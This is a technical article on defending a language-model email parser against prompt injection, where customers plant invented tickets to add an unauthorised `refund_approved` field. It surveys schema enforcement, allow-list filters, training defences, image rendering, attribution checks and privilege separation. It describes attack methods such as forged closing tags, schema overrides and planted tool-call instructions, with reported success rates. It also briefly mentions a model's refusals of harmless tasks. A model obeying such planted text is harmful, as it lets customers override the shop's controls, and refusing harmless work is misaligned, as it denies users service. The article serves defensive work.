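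Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's office-chat tasks. A language model that cleaned the text before the agent read it stopped every attack in the standard set. When the attackers disguised their commands as harmless metadata and revised the attempts that failed, 30% of the attacks succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis found that common agent benchmarks also leave parts of the attack space untested. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of commands is therefore weak evidence that a parser will also ignore invented tickets, particularly if the attacker can revise them after each failure.

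## Restricting the fields a parser can write

Even if a parser sometimes follows invented tickets, other software can limit which fields are accepted by enforcing a list of permitted fields. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing a field that isn't on the list. Validation rejects a finished ticket that contains such a field, and an allow-list filter removes the field but keeps the rest of the ticket. These controls apply however a customer words an email, but they won't block `refund_approved` if it is on the list.

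### Blocking tokens during generation

For constrained decoding, software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the output. Each time the model has calculated probabilities for the next token, the software sets those of the forbidden tokens to zero. It then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is:

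q(t) = p(t) / Z if the schema permits token t, and q(t) = 0 if it doesn't

Here p(t) is the model's own probability for the token, and Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls Z the feasible mass.

Suppose a customer's email contains example tickets with a `refund_approved` field. In this invented case, after writing `issue`, the model gives a comma a probability of 55%, a closing bracket 40%, and tokens that would break the JSON 5%. If the schema lists `refund_approved` as an optional field, the comma and the bracket are both legal, so their total probability, Z, is 0.95. Dividing by Z raises the comma to 58% and the bracket to 42%, which makes the unauthorised field slightly more likely.

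If the schema has only `customer_name`, `order_id` and `issue`, the comma is illegal too, because no field is left to follow it. The bracket is then the only legal token, so Z is 0.40 and the bracket's probability becomes 100%. The customer could add 50 more invented tickets without getting another field into the output.

### What a schema permits by default

Developers usually write schemas in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON. The shop's schema might look like this:

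```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_name": {"type": "string"},
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
    "issue": {"type": "string"},
    "refund_approved": {"type": "boolean"}
  },
  "required": ["customer_name", "order_id", "issue"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `properties` keyword describes the fields the developer knows about, and `required` lists those that must appear, but neither forbids other fields. The JSON Schema reference explains that extra fields are allowed by default, unless `additionalProperties` restricts them. For example, a test file in the Go programming language project has a schema that lists `foo` and `bar`, and an object that also contains `quux` is still valid.

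So the shop's schema rejects a ticket with `"account_credit": 50` only because of its last line. The setting applies only to the object it appears in, so a schema with nested objects needs it in every object.

It is easy to overlook that schemas accept undeclared fields by default. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, collected the schemas of 5,778 tools that developers had published for AI agents, and every one accepted undeclared fields at the top level. dottxt, a vendor of structured-output software, warns that a model may add a helpful-looking `notes` or `timestamp` field, which passes validation silently.

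### What strict modes guarantee

The large providers offer constrained decoding as a setting, but they support different parts of JSON Schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and the equivalent guides from OpenAI and Google set these rules:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared fields | Schema must forbid them | Schema must forbid them | Schema can allow or forbid them |
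| Optional fields | None, but a field may allow null | Up to 24 per request | Any field not listed as required |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Supported | Not supported | Supported |
| Large schemas | Up to 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting | Rejects those too complex to compile | May reject very large or deeply nested ones |

Google's guide doesn't state a default for undeclared fields, so a developer should forbid them explicitly and test that the setting works.

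Optional fields suit the shop because a parser can leave out `refund_approved` when there is nothing to record. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested six commercial models with no attacker, and five left out an optional field in all 40 of their calls. With OpenAI's strict mode, which requires every field, the calls were always complete.

Anthropic advises developers to make fields required where possible, since each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. The shop should still make `refund_approved` optional, or at least let it be null.

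Developers can also undo the protection by accident. When they don't know the field names in advance, Anthropic suggests using a list of items that each have a `key` and a `value`. The model can then put any name in `key`. A program that turns the list back into ordinary fields would accept both `account_credit` and `refund_approved`, even though the schema forbids undeclared fields.

The guarantees have exceptions besides refusals and replies that hit the length limit. Anthropic's models may change the capitalisation of a value from a fixed list. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns users of its model-testing software that some models ignore the strict setting, so its *Structured Output* advises them to keep validating replies in their own code.

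### Rejecting a ticket or dropping a field

A validator is ordinary code that checks a finished reply against a schema. If the reply contains `account_credit` and the schema forbids undeclared fields, the validator rejects the whole ticket. The application can then pass the email to an employee or ask the model to try again. If the reply contains `"refund_approved": true`, the ticket passes, because the schema includes that field.

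Rejection draws attention to a problem, but it also costs the shop tickets that are correct apart from one harmless extra key. An allow-list filter keeps those tickets. In Python, it can be as short as this:

```python
allowed = {"customer_name", "order_id", "issue"}
ticket = {key: value for key, value in reply.items() if key in allowed}
```

The filter copies only three fields, so it drops `refund_approved` whatever its value. It also drops `refundApproved` and other variant spellings, which a list of forbidden names would have to anticipate. The developer should log each dropped field, since otherwise nobody will notice that the parser is following customers' examples. The payment software should receive only the filtered ticket. For agents, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz similarly recommend parsing each call once, keeping only the approved fields and passing on that result.

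This filter's list omits `refund_approved` because the developer decided which fields a customer may set. Many developers would instead generate the list from the schema, which would let `refund_approved` through.

None of these controls checks whether a permitted value is true, so a wrong order number or a false claim under `issue` would still get through.

### When blocking one field produces another

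If the schema includes an optional reserved field such as `refund_approved`, constrained decoding could turn a harmless attack into a dangerous one. Suppose the customer's invented tickets contain `account_credit`, which the schema forbids. After `issue`, the model assigns 55% probability to a comma and 45% to a closing bracket. After a comma, it assigns 99% to `account_credit` and 1% to `refund_approved`. Constrained decoding blocks `account_credit`, so the chance that the model writes `refund_approved` next rises from 0.55% to 55%. These probabilities are made up, and the example assumes that each field name is a single token.

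The decoder allows the comma but then blocks `account_credit`. That again leaves `refund_approved` as the only legal continuation, so its probability rises from 1% to 100%.

| Control | Tickets with `account_credit` | Tickets with `refund_approved` |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.45% | 0.55% |
| Constrained decoding | 0% | 55% |
| Validation, with retries until a ticket passes | 0% | 1.21% |
| Filter that keeps the schema's four fields | 0% | 0.55% |
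| Filter that keeps the three customer fields | 0% | 0% |

Validation does much better than constrained decoding here because it discards the whole reply and lets the model start again, while constrained decoding can't go back and remove the comma after `issue`. On the new attempt, the model usually closes the object there.

This result follows from the formula, but how often it would happen in practice is unknown. A model given the schema may assign `account_credit` a much lower probability, and it might write `false` after `refund_approved`. The problem can't arise in this form with OpenAI's strict mode, where every ticket has to contain the field anyway. Developers who add constrained decoding should still count reserved fields before and after the change, because a fall in undeclared fields could hide a rise in reserved ones.

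### Prompted and enforced output on real documents

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) examined whether enforcing a schema makes ordinary extraction worse. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic processed each of 35 PDF documents twice, once with the schema in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. The documents included credit agreements, research papers, résumés, sports results and company financial reports, and the schemas had between 12 and 369 fields.

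Enforcement reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, mainly because providers refused some of the schemas. Prompting alone produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts at the résumés, but all three providers rejected the 31-field résumé schema when it was enforced, so there was no output. The 369-field financial schema produced no valid output with or without enforcement.

Where enforcement did produce output, the share of fields that passed the accuracy check went up in some cases and down in others:

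| Model | Credit agreements, prompted | Credit agreements, enforced | Research papers, prompted | Research papers, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 88.5% | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 83.8% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 32.3% |

The two Claude models couldn't read the credit agreements, which exceeded Anthropic's page limit. On research papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 49.0% to zero and Claude Opus 4.5 from 16.7% to zero.

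Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may have competed with GPT-5's attention to the credit agreements. But that doesn't explain why the same model improved so much on research papers, where it had produced no valid output when prompted. There were only ten credit agreements, with 13 fields each, so a couple of bad replies could account for much of the drop.

These results have little bearing on the shop, whose four-field schema is far simpler than any in the benchmark. They matter more to a company with hundreds of fields, which may be unable to use constrained decoding and have to rely on its own validator and filter. The models now have successors, and providers may have changed their limits.

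### Do constraints make answers worse?

Reddy and colleagues argue that restricting the fields a model can write can lead it to a wrong answer. Their example is the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, where x is 14. When the model had to reply with a JSON object containing only the answer, it wrote 27, which is the result of the first step, dividing 81 by 3. Without this restriction, the model would probably have begun with a word such as "Ok", but the grammar required a bracket.

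They argue that the harm depends on Z, the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. If Z is close to 1, the model would almost certainly have written a permitted token anyway, so the constraint changes very little. If Z is small, the constraint forces the model to write tokens to which it gave little probability. They measure this distortion as log(1/Z) at each step and add it up over the reply.

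Their remedy is to let the model write an unconstrained draft first, then put the draft in the prompt and generate the JSON with the constraint on. This raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5% across six models and four sets of maths and logic problems. The models were fairly small, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

Nguyen and colleagues take the other side. They argue that earlier studies compared constrained replies with free-text replies to different prompts, and so blamed the constraint for losses that came from the change of prompt and format. When everything else stays the same, they prove that

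P(correct, constrained) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where the Zs are the feasible masses at each step on the way to the correct answer. Since no Z is greater than 1, the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely. The proof requires the correct answer to be legal under the schema, and it counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong.

They also tested this on the task of joining the last letters of several names. Six Qwen models reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer. Constraining the extraction raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points for all six. The results were less consistent when the models had to reason inside a JSON object. Compared with free text, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 78.4%, while Qwen3.5-4B's fell from 81.6% to 71.6%.

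The two positions are compatible because the proof holds the model's reasoning fixed, whereas the format in the equation example left no room for reasoning. A developer can avoid most of the harm by letting the model reason before the constraint begins. The shop's parser needs little reasoning anyway, since it mainly copies a name and an order number.

The proof still allows unauthorised fields to become more likely. In the `account_credit` example, a correct ticket ends after `issue`, and its probability is 45% with or without constrained decoding. But constrained decoding raises the probability of a ticket with `refund_approved` from 0.55% to 55%. A constraint can therefore leave the correct answer as likely as before while replacing errors a program would detect with errors it would miss.

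Developers should separately count outputs that are valid but wrong. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) attributes this advice to Jaideep Ray, who found that strict enforcement made every output from some very small models valid but lowered their accuracy.

### The schema is also part of the prompt

A schema can include a description of each field. In IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft of the standard, these descriptions are annotations, which typically document what a field means. Language models also take them as input. Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, and Google tells developers to use descriptions to guide the model.

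In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested what happens when descriptions contradict the developer's instructions. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories by how each message made its argument. The categories had made-up names, such as "tomil" and "varek", so a model could learn their meaning only from the definitions. The system prompt always gave the correct definitions. In the conflicting version, the schema gave the same definitions but attached them to the wrong categories.

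| Model, without extended reasoning | Correct prompt only | Conflicting schema added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 93.8% |

Guessing would give 25%, so Haiku must have followed the wrong definitions most of the time rather than just being confused by the contradiction. GPT-5.5 lost far more accuracy than the older GPT-5.4, and turning on reasoning barely helped it (75.8%), so a developer can't assume that a newer model will give the prompt priority.

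The experiment had one output field and a small set of messages, and the contradiction was as strong as possible. In further tests with several fields, moving definitions between the prompt and the schema had no reliable effect. The results are still a good reason for the shop to check its descriptions. If the one for `refund_approved` reads "true if the customer should get a refund", it instructs the parser to make a decision that belongs to staff, even if the prompt forbids it. A better description would tell the parser to leave the field out of tickets based on customers' emails, although the model may not follow this instruction.

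Limits on values can also become mere instructions. Anthropic's strict mode doesn't support a minimum for numbers, so its developer software moves the limit into the field's description. Some versions then check the reply against the original schema, but with the others the developer has to add that check.

Adding a schema may also lead developers to remove their examples. A Google developer guide hosted by Mintlify advises against putting sample JSON in the prompt with a schema, because this can lower quality. But the shop's own examples probably make `refund_approved` less likely. If the developer removes them, the customer's invented tickets may be the only examples left in the prompt.

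An attacker who can write the schema, such as the operator of a third-party tool, can influence a model through the fields the schema declares. The shop's customers can't write the schema, but Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found more generally that models fill the fields a schema declares. Leaving `refund_approved` out of the schema for customers' emails therefore gives the model nowhere to record an approval and removes the suggestion that a ticket might need one. The shop would then need a second schema for staff notes and a reliable way to tell which schema to use.

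## Making the model disregard examples in untrusted text

The shop may have to keep `refund_approved` in the parser's schema, for instance because staff notes and customers' emails arrive in the same inbox. Whether the field appears then depends partly on w, the probability in the earlier formula that the model takes a customer's invented tickets as a guide to its own output. Several kinds of defence could lower w, but researchers have tested nearly all of them against commands, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well they work against examples.

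### Marking the customer's text

The simplest method is to put the untrusted text, such as an email, between tags and tell the model that everything inside them is data. Some developers also repeat the task after the untrusted text, so that the prompt ends with a trusted instruction. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested repetition on a shopping agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, with another language model as the attacker. Repeating the request wasn't worthwhile in this test, because it reduced the attack success rate only from 88.9% to 72.7% and also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack from 73.6% to 65.0%.

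Tags are vulnerable because a customer can type the closing tag and continue as if he were the developer. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by reserving special tokens as separators. The program that assembles the prompt removes anything from the data that could imitate them. Databases avoid a similar problem by accepting a query and its data as separate inputs.

Even with a boundary that nobody can forge, the model can still read the invented tickets. A filter for separators also does nothing about tickets with no speaker labels, since they aren't written to look like text from outside the email.

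The wording of a mark can also matter. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) put a wrong answer before each of 500 multiple-choice questions and changed only the label before that answer. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer 95.6% of the time after "Instruction:", 80.2% after "Reference:", 72.4% with no label and 11.4% after "Example:". With no planted answer, it got 85.4% of the questions right. Three other models also gave the wrong answer less often after "Example:" than after "Instruction:", by 53 to 73 percentage points.

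The planted text was a claim about the answer, and labeling a claim as an example suggests that it doesn't apply to the present question, so this result doesn't show that models ignore examples. An invented ticket influences the output through its form, and the label "Example:" might make a model more likely to copy that form, because developers often put the same label on their own examples. The shop should test the label before wrapping customers' emails in it.

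Two of the smaller experiments are more useful to the shop. When used alone, the label "Reference:" led GPT-5.5 to the wrong answer 82.6% of the time, but only 28.2% of the time when an "Example:" label enclosed it, so a developer's outer label may weaken one that a customer writes inside the email. When the wrong answer came in a short passage, which is closer to an email, the gap between the "Instruction:" and "Example:" labels shrank from 84 points to 16. Zhu and colleagues don't recommend labels as a defence on their own.

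### Training on planted commands

StruQ also trains the model to respect its separators. The researchers took Llama and Mistral models that had no instruction training and trained them on a mix of ordinary tasks and tasks whose data contained an extra instruction. The correct reply always followed the developer's instruction and ignored the extra one. After this training, every handwritten attack succeeded less than 2% of the time, and the models lost little or no usefulness. Attacks optimised by a program succeeded more often. One that needs access to the model's weights still succeeded 58% of the time against Llama, down from 97%.

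The fake completion resembles an example more than the other attacks do, but the model fails that test only if it obeys the new command at the end.

SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, two later projects with the same first author, use direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse replies. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pairs are built for Meta SecAlign. Meta SecAlign takes a task with some data and plants an instruction from a different task at the start or end of the data. The better reply is what the original model writes without the planted instruction, and the worse reply is what it writes when it carries out that instruction.

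Meta SecAlign then minimises the following loss, where g is the better reply, b the worse one, x the clean prompt and x′ the prompt with the planted instruction:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(g | x′) / π₀(g | x′)) − log(π(b | x′) / π₀(b | x′))])

π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the trained model comes to prefer g more strongly than the original did on the same prompt. SecPO changes one thing. In the two terms for the original model, it replaces x′ with x, so the comparison is with how the original behaves when there is no attack.

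Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model favours the good reply by 100 to 1 on a clean prompt and the bad reply by 100 to 1 on an attacked one. Training brings the odds on the attacked prompt to 1 to 1. Meta SecAlign measures this against the original model's odds on the attacked prompt, so the trained model scores 100 times better and there is little pressure to improve further. The baseline in SecPO is the original model's odds on the clean prompt, and the trained model is still 100 times worse than that.

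SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each training prompt, one language model proposes eight wordings of the planted command, the model in training replies to all of them, and a second language model scores the replies. The best wording goes into the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the training uses the most effective wording found. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers then reused the same attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, with these results:

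| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Original | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts per case | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Attack success, DTaP, a harder set of agent tasks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Average of six other usefulness tests | 88.9% | 88.4% | 89.1% |

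Meta SecAlign appears to stop nearly all attacks in the first row but almost none in the second. SecPO resists attacks far better with no visible drawback, although the second row covers only 80 cases and the researchers had switched off the model's reasoning. Both of SecPO's changes contributed. In a separate test with up to 800 attempts, stronger training attacks alone cut the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss cut it to 13.3%.

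Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model carries out the planted instruction. An email that contains only invented tickets has no instruction, so their definition doesn't cover it. But some of the attacks that still worked resemble the shop's problem. In 75 of 140 successes on DTaP, the agent also finished the user's task. For example, one file listed an unrelated piece of code among the steps needed for the tests to pass, and the agent wrote it along with the repair the user had asked for. A parser that fills in Dana's three fields correctly and then adds a fourth would make much the same mistake.

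A developer could extend the recipe to examples by planting invented tickets in an email, using the normal three-field ticket as the better reply and the four-field ticket as the worse one, and training on many such pairs with different fields. Apparently nobody has published this experiment. It might not work, because similar training didn't stop each further example from having an effect in Anil and colleagues' experiments. Their models had no separate role for untrusted text, though, and such a role might make the training more effective. The shop would also need a model it can train, which rules out many commercial ones.

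### Showing the email as an image

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that needs no training. Software turns the untrusted text into an image of black letters on a white background for the model to read, while the developer's instructions stay as text. The idea is that providers teach models to obey instructions mainly through text, while images usually appear in training as something to describe.

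In a preliminary test, six models received two conflicting harmless instructions, one as text and one in an image. They followed the text instruction between 2 and 300 times as often as the one in the image. When only one instruction was present, they nearly always followed it in either form, so they could read the images.

The main tests used ten models and two benchmarks. In DirectInject, the user asks for a summary of a document and answers to three questions about it, but the document contains planted instructions to make an unrelated tool call, such as a money transfer. In AgentDojo, the instructions are planted in a tool's output. A coding agent proposed and tested more than 30 wordings for the attacks, and the researchers kept the seven that worked most consistently. One contains worked examples in which notes in a document become tool calls. Another overrides the output schema by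 specifying JSON with an extra required field for the attacker's action.

They then tried stronger attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Two automated methods searched for new wordings, and seven human experts spent 144 hours doing the same. The last column below counts a case as broken if any of these wordings worked.

| Attack success, text → image | DirectInject, seven wordings | AgentDojo, seven wordings | AgentDojo banking, stronger attacks |
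|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0.0% | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100.0% → 97.8% |

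Zhang and colleagues report one combined rate for the seven wordings, so the examples and the schema override have no separate success rates. But no wording worked on the first four models in DirectInject when the document was an image, so the examples and the schema override must both have failed there. On GPT-5.5 they failed even when the document was text. The example-based wording probably worked on some other models as text, since the researchers would have had little reason to keep it otherwise.

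This comes closest to testing a defence against examples, but every wording, including the one with examples, also states what the attacker wants done. In addition, the attack succeeds if the model calls a tool, which is a bigger step than adding a key to an object it is already writing.

In the usefulness results, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed at the user's own task mostly under two wordings, the schema override and one that dictates a sequence of reasoning steps. Some replies were empty or contained only part of the JSON, and others followed the attacker's schema. With images, failures under these two wordings fell from 51 to 14. An image can therefore weaken the effect of untrusted text on the form of a reply, at least in one model and when the text openly demands that form.

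It is unknown whether presenting the email as an image would weaken the influence of invented tickets that contain no instructions. An image contributes no text tokens for an induction head to match, so the model might be less likely to copy a key literally. But a model that can read four-field tickets in an image can also infer that tickets have four fields. If the model writes out the email while reasoning, the tickets become text again.

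Images also cause problems for a parser, whose job is largely to copy names and numbers exactly. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to transcribe the AgentDojo images and checked every word that contained a digit, an @ sign or part of a web address. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 92.7% of these right and GPT-5.4 nano 92.5%, compared with 100% for text. Many of the errors were in long runs of digits. An order number like 48213 would probably be copied correctly, but a 20-digit tracking number might not, and the wrong number would look normal. In tests on programming and customer service, the image defence raised the cost of using the models by about 26 to 55%. For two of three models, the success rate on programming tasks also fell by 9 or 10 percentage points, while the customer-service results hardly changed.

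The protection may not last either. When the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions in images, attacks through images became 13 to 19 percentage points more successful. Providers could unintentionally cause the same effect by training models to operate computers from screenshots. The defence also does nothing against a customer who attaches a screenshot of an invented ticket, because that ticket is already an image.

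### Measuring what influenced a field

CausalArmor works at the other end of the process. When an agent proposes a risky action, such as sending money, software estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to that choice. It removes one part at a time and recalculates the action's probability:

Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

Y is the proposed action, C is the whole prompt, X is the part removed, and |Y| is the length of the action in tokens. A large Δ means the action would have been much less likely without that part. By default, the software flags any piece of untrusted text with a larger Δ than the user's request. A language model then removes the instructions from the flagged text, the software blanks out the agent's reasoning from that point on, and the agent chooses an action again.

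The probabilities this requires are often unavailable from commercial models, so Kim and colleagues calculate them with a small open model, Gemma 3 12B. On the shopping agent, the method cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. With no attack, the defended agent completed 71.0% of its tasks, compared with 73.6% undefended, and took 38% longer. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate averaged 0.29% across agents and attacks, or 1.75% if the software left the old reasoning in place.

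In principle, this approach works better on examples than a search for commands does, because it measures the text's effect regardless of what the text looks like. In the earlier invented figures, four tickets in an email raised the probability of `refund_approved` from 1% to 55%. Removing all four gives a difference of ln(0.55 / 0.01), or about 4.0 before dividing by length, even though none of them contains a command. But the three AgentDojo attacks in the study were all commands, so this advantage is untested.

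It also depends on removing the tickets together. With ten tickets, the same figures give a probability of 99.9%. Removing any one of them lowers it only to 99.8%, so each ticket on its own appears to have almost no influence. CausalArmor treats each tool result as one piece, which would keep the tickets in a single email together. But an attacker could spread them over several emails in a thread. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest testing groups of pieces in future.

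A more basic difficulty is that a direct copy of CausalArmor would flag nearly every correct ticket a parser produces. An agent's actions should come mainly from the user's request, so it is suspicious when a web page has more influence. But when a parser fills in Dana's order number, the number should come entirely from her email. Removing the email would lower the probability of `48213` almost to zero, while the developer's instructions contribute much less.

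The shop doesn't need the check for `refund_approved`, because it already knows that a customer's email isn't authorised to set that field and can drop it. The check would be more useful for permitted fields, where it could reveal that an order number came from an invented ticket rather than the complaint. Even then, the cleaning step would need new instructions, because a model told to remove commands might leave the tickets in place. A small model might also respond to examples less strongly than the parser does, since Anil and colleagues found that larger models learned faster from examples on many tasks.

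### Why the parser can't ignore the email

A defence for a parser has to make the model use an email's contents without taking direction from them. Chen and colleagues distinguish between disregarding planted text and processing text that looks like an instruction as ordinary data. SecPO's training aims at the first, but the shop needs the second because the suspicious part of an email may contain facts the parser needs. If Dana pastes in last year's ticket and writes that the problem is the same as before, the parser has to fill in `issue` with the old ticket's description of the fault, without also copying the approved refund.

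Training on the first goal doesn't necessarily stop a model from using data. The SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 71.7% of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents have to change their plans according to what they read. The original model completed the same share. Anthropic's Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to refusals of harmless tasks. Similarly, a parser that refused every email containing something like a ticket would have a low unauthorised-field rate, but it would also reject legitimate customer emails.

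The developer could also demonstrate the correct behaviour with trusted counter-examples, each pairing an email that contains four-field tickets with a correct ticket that has only the three permitted fields. This would be a weak defence if it only added evidence for three fields. If each counter-example lowered the log-odds of the extra field by 1.2, as much as each invented ticket raises them, three counter-examples would reduce the probability from 55% to about 3%, but the attacker could bring it back to 55% by pasting in three more tickets.

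A counter-example might do more than that, because it also shows that tickets inside an email are part of the customer's text. That would lower w, which the attacker can't easily undo by adding more tickets. With the earlier values of 0.95 and 0.01 for the two cases, lowering w from 0.1 to 0.02 would cut the chance of an unauthorised field from about 10% to 3%, however many tickets the email contained.

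The available evidence is discouraging but indirect. Difficult examples helped Codex little in Zhuo and colleagues' tests, but the difficulties were harmless, such as typing errors and rewordings. The result therefore doesn't settle whether counter-examples would help a current parser against invented tickets. Counter-examples could also do harm, since each one puts `refund_approved` into every prompt, including those for emails that don't mention it. The developer should write them by hand, keep them in the fixed prompt, and run all four versions of the email test with and without them before relying on them.

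## Checking who may set each field

Web developers dealt with unauthorised fields long before anyone used a language model as a parser. Suppose the shop's website has a complaint form with boxes for a name, an order number and a description. The browser sends these to the server as named fields, but the customer controls the browser and can add `refund_approved` set to true. If the server copies every field it receives into the ticket, the customer can approve her own refund.

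Developers call this flaw mass assignment. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes it in *CWE-915 Improperly Controlled Modification of Dynamically-Determined Object Attributes* as a failure to control which fields of an object an outside input may modify. It is still common. GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists 363 entries under CWE-915. One from May 2026 concerns FlowiseAI, a tool for building language model applications. Its code copied a client's whole request into a stored record, so the client could set `workspaceId` and take over an evaluation from someone else's workspace.

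### A list of fields for each caller

CIRCL recommends listing the fields that a request may modify rather than the forbidden ones. A single list isn't enough for the shop, because staff are allowed to set a field that customers aren't. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, describes attackers adding fields such as `discount_rate` and `approval_required` to requests. This works when the software doesn't check which fields the current user should control. Acunetix, a web security scanner vendor, advises explicitly checking permissions for each field before any read or write.

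The same remedy works for a parser. In OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a non-profit that publishes security guidance advises developers to treat the model "as any other user" and validate its output before other software acts on it. The shop still has to decide which user. The parser runs on the shop's server, so a developer could easily treat its output as the shop's own. But customers' emails largely determine that output, so it should carry only a customer's permissions:

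```python
allowed = {
    "customer": {"customer_name", "order_id", "issue"},
    "staff": {"customer_name", "order_id", "issue", "refund_approved"},
}
ticket = {key: value for key, value in reply.items() if key in allowed[sender]}
```

The value of `sender` must come from something the customer can't write, such as a staff login. The "From" line of an email isn't enough, because anyone can forge it. Letting the parser work out the sender would be worse, because the invented tickets could then influence that field too.

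Sometimes one prompt contains text from several people. For example, an employee might forward Dana's email with the note "Fine to refund". If the parser reads both together and writes `"refund_approved": true`, the output doesn't show whether the value came from the note or from an old ticket that Dana pasted into the email. The safe rule is to keep a field only if every author in the prompt is allowed to set it. Dana isn't allowed to approve refunds, so this rule drops the approval.

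A simpler option is to stop using the parser for approvals. An employee clicks a button in the staff system, the system records who clicked it, and the payment software reads only that record. The parser can then set the same three fields no matter who wrote the text. The parser's code should update only those fields instead of replacing the whole ticket, or Dana's next email could erase a genuine approval.

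With this arrangement, a customer's examples can't set `refund_approved` in the stored ticket, even if trained resistance fails and the schema still includes the field.

### Separating reading from acting

Privilege separation divides a program so that the part exposed to untrusted input can do little harm. For the shop, a parser with no tools reads the email, and a separate component acts on the filtered ticket. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should be designed so that the text cannot trigger any consequential action.

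One of their six patterns uses two models, an idea they credit to the programmer Simon Willison. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to open a ticket for each new complaint. A privileged model, which can use tools, reads the employee's request but never the emails. It calls a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract the order number and the complaint from Dana's email. Ordinary software stores the results as `$ORDER` and `$ISSUE` and gives the privileged model only those names. The privileged model then writes a call that creates a ticket from `$ORDER` and `$ISSUE`, and the software fills in the values when it makes the call.

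Invented tickets in the email can still mislead the quarantined model, but they never reach the privileged model, so they can't change which tool it calls or which fields it passes on.

A related pattern has the privileged model write a short program before anyone opens the email:

```python
email = inbox.read(message)
fields = parse(email)
tickets.create(order=fields.order_id, issue=fields.issue)
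```

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite CaMeL, a 2025 framework by Debenedetti and others, as an example of this pattern. CaMeL also records which source each value came from, known as its provenance, and checks that record against written policies before a tool runs. A value computed from two sources keeps a record of both. The shop's policy could require that a refund have an approval from the staff system. If a program tried to use a value from Dana's email as the approval, the check would stop the payment.

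CaMeL is most useful for assistants whose tasks change between requests. The shop's parser always does the same job, so the developer can write those three lines once and doesn't need a privileged model.

Neither pattern guarantees that the values are true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails a user's schedule to his boss. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. Provenance also doesn't help within a single email, because an order number from Dana's complaint and one from a ticket she pasted below it would both have her email as their source.

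### Using a parser as the defence

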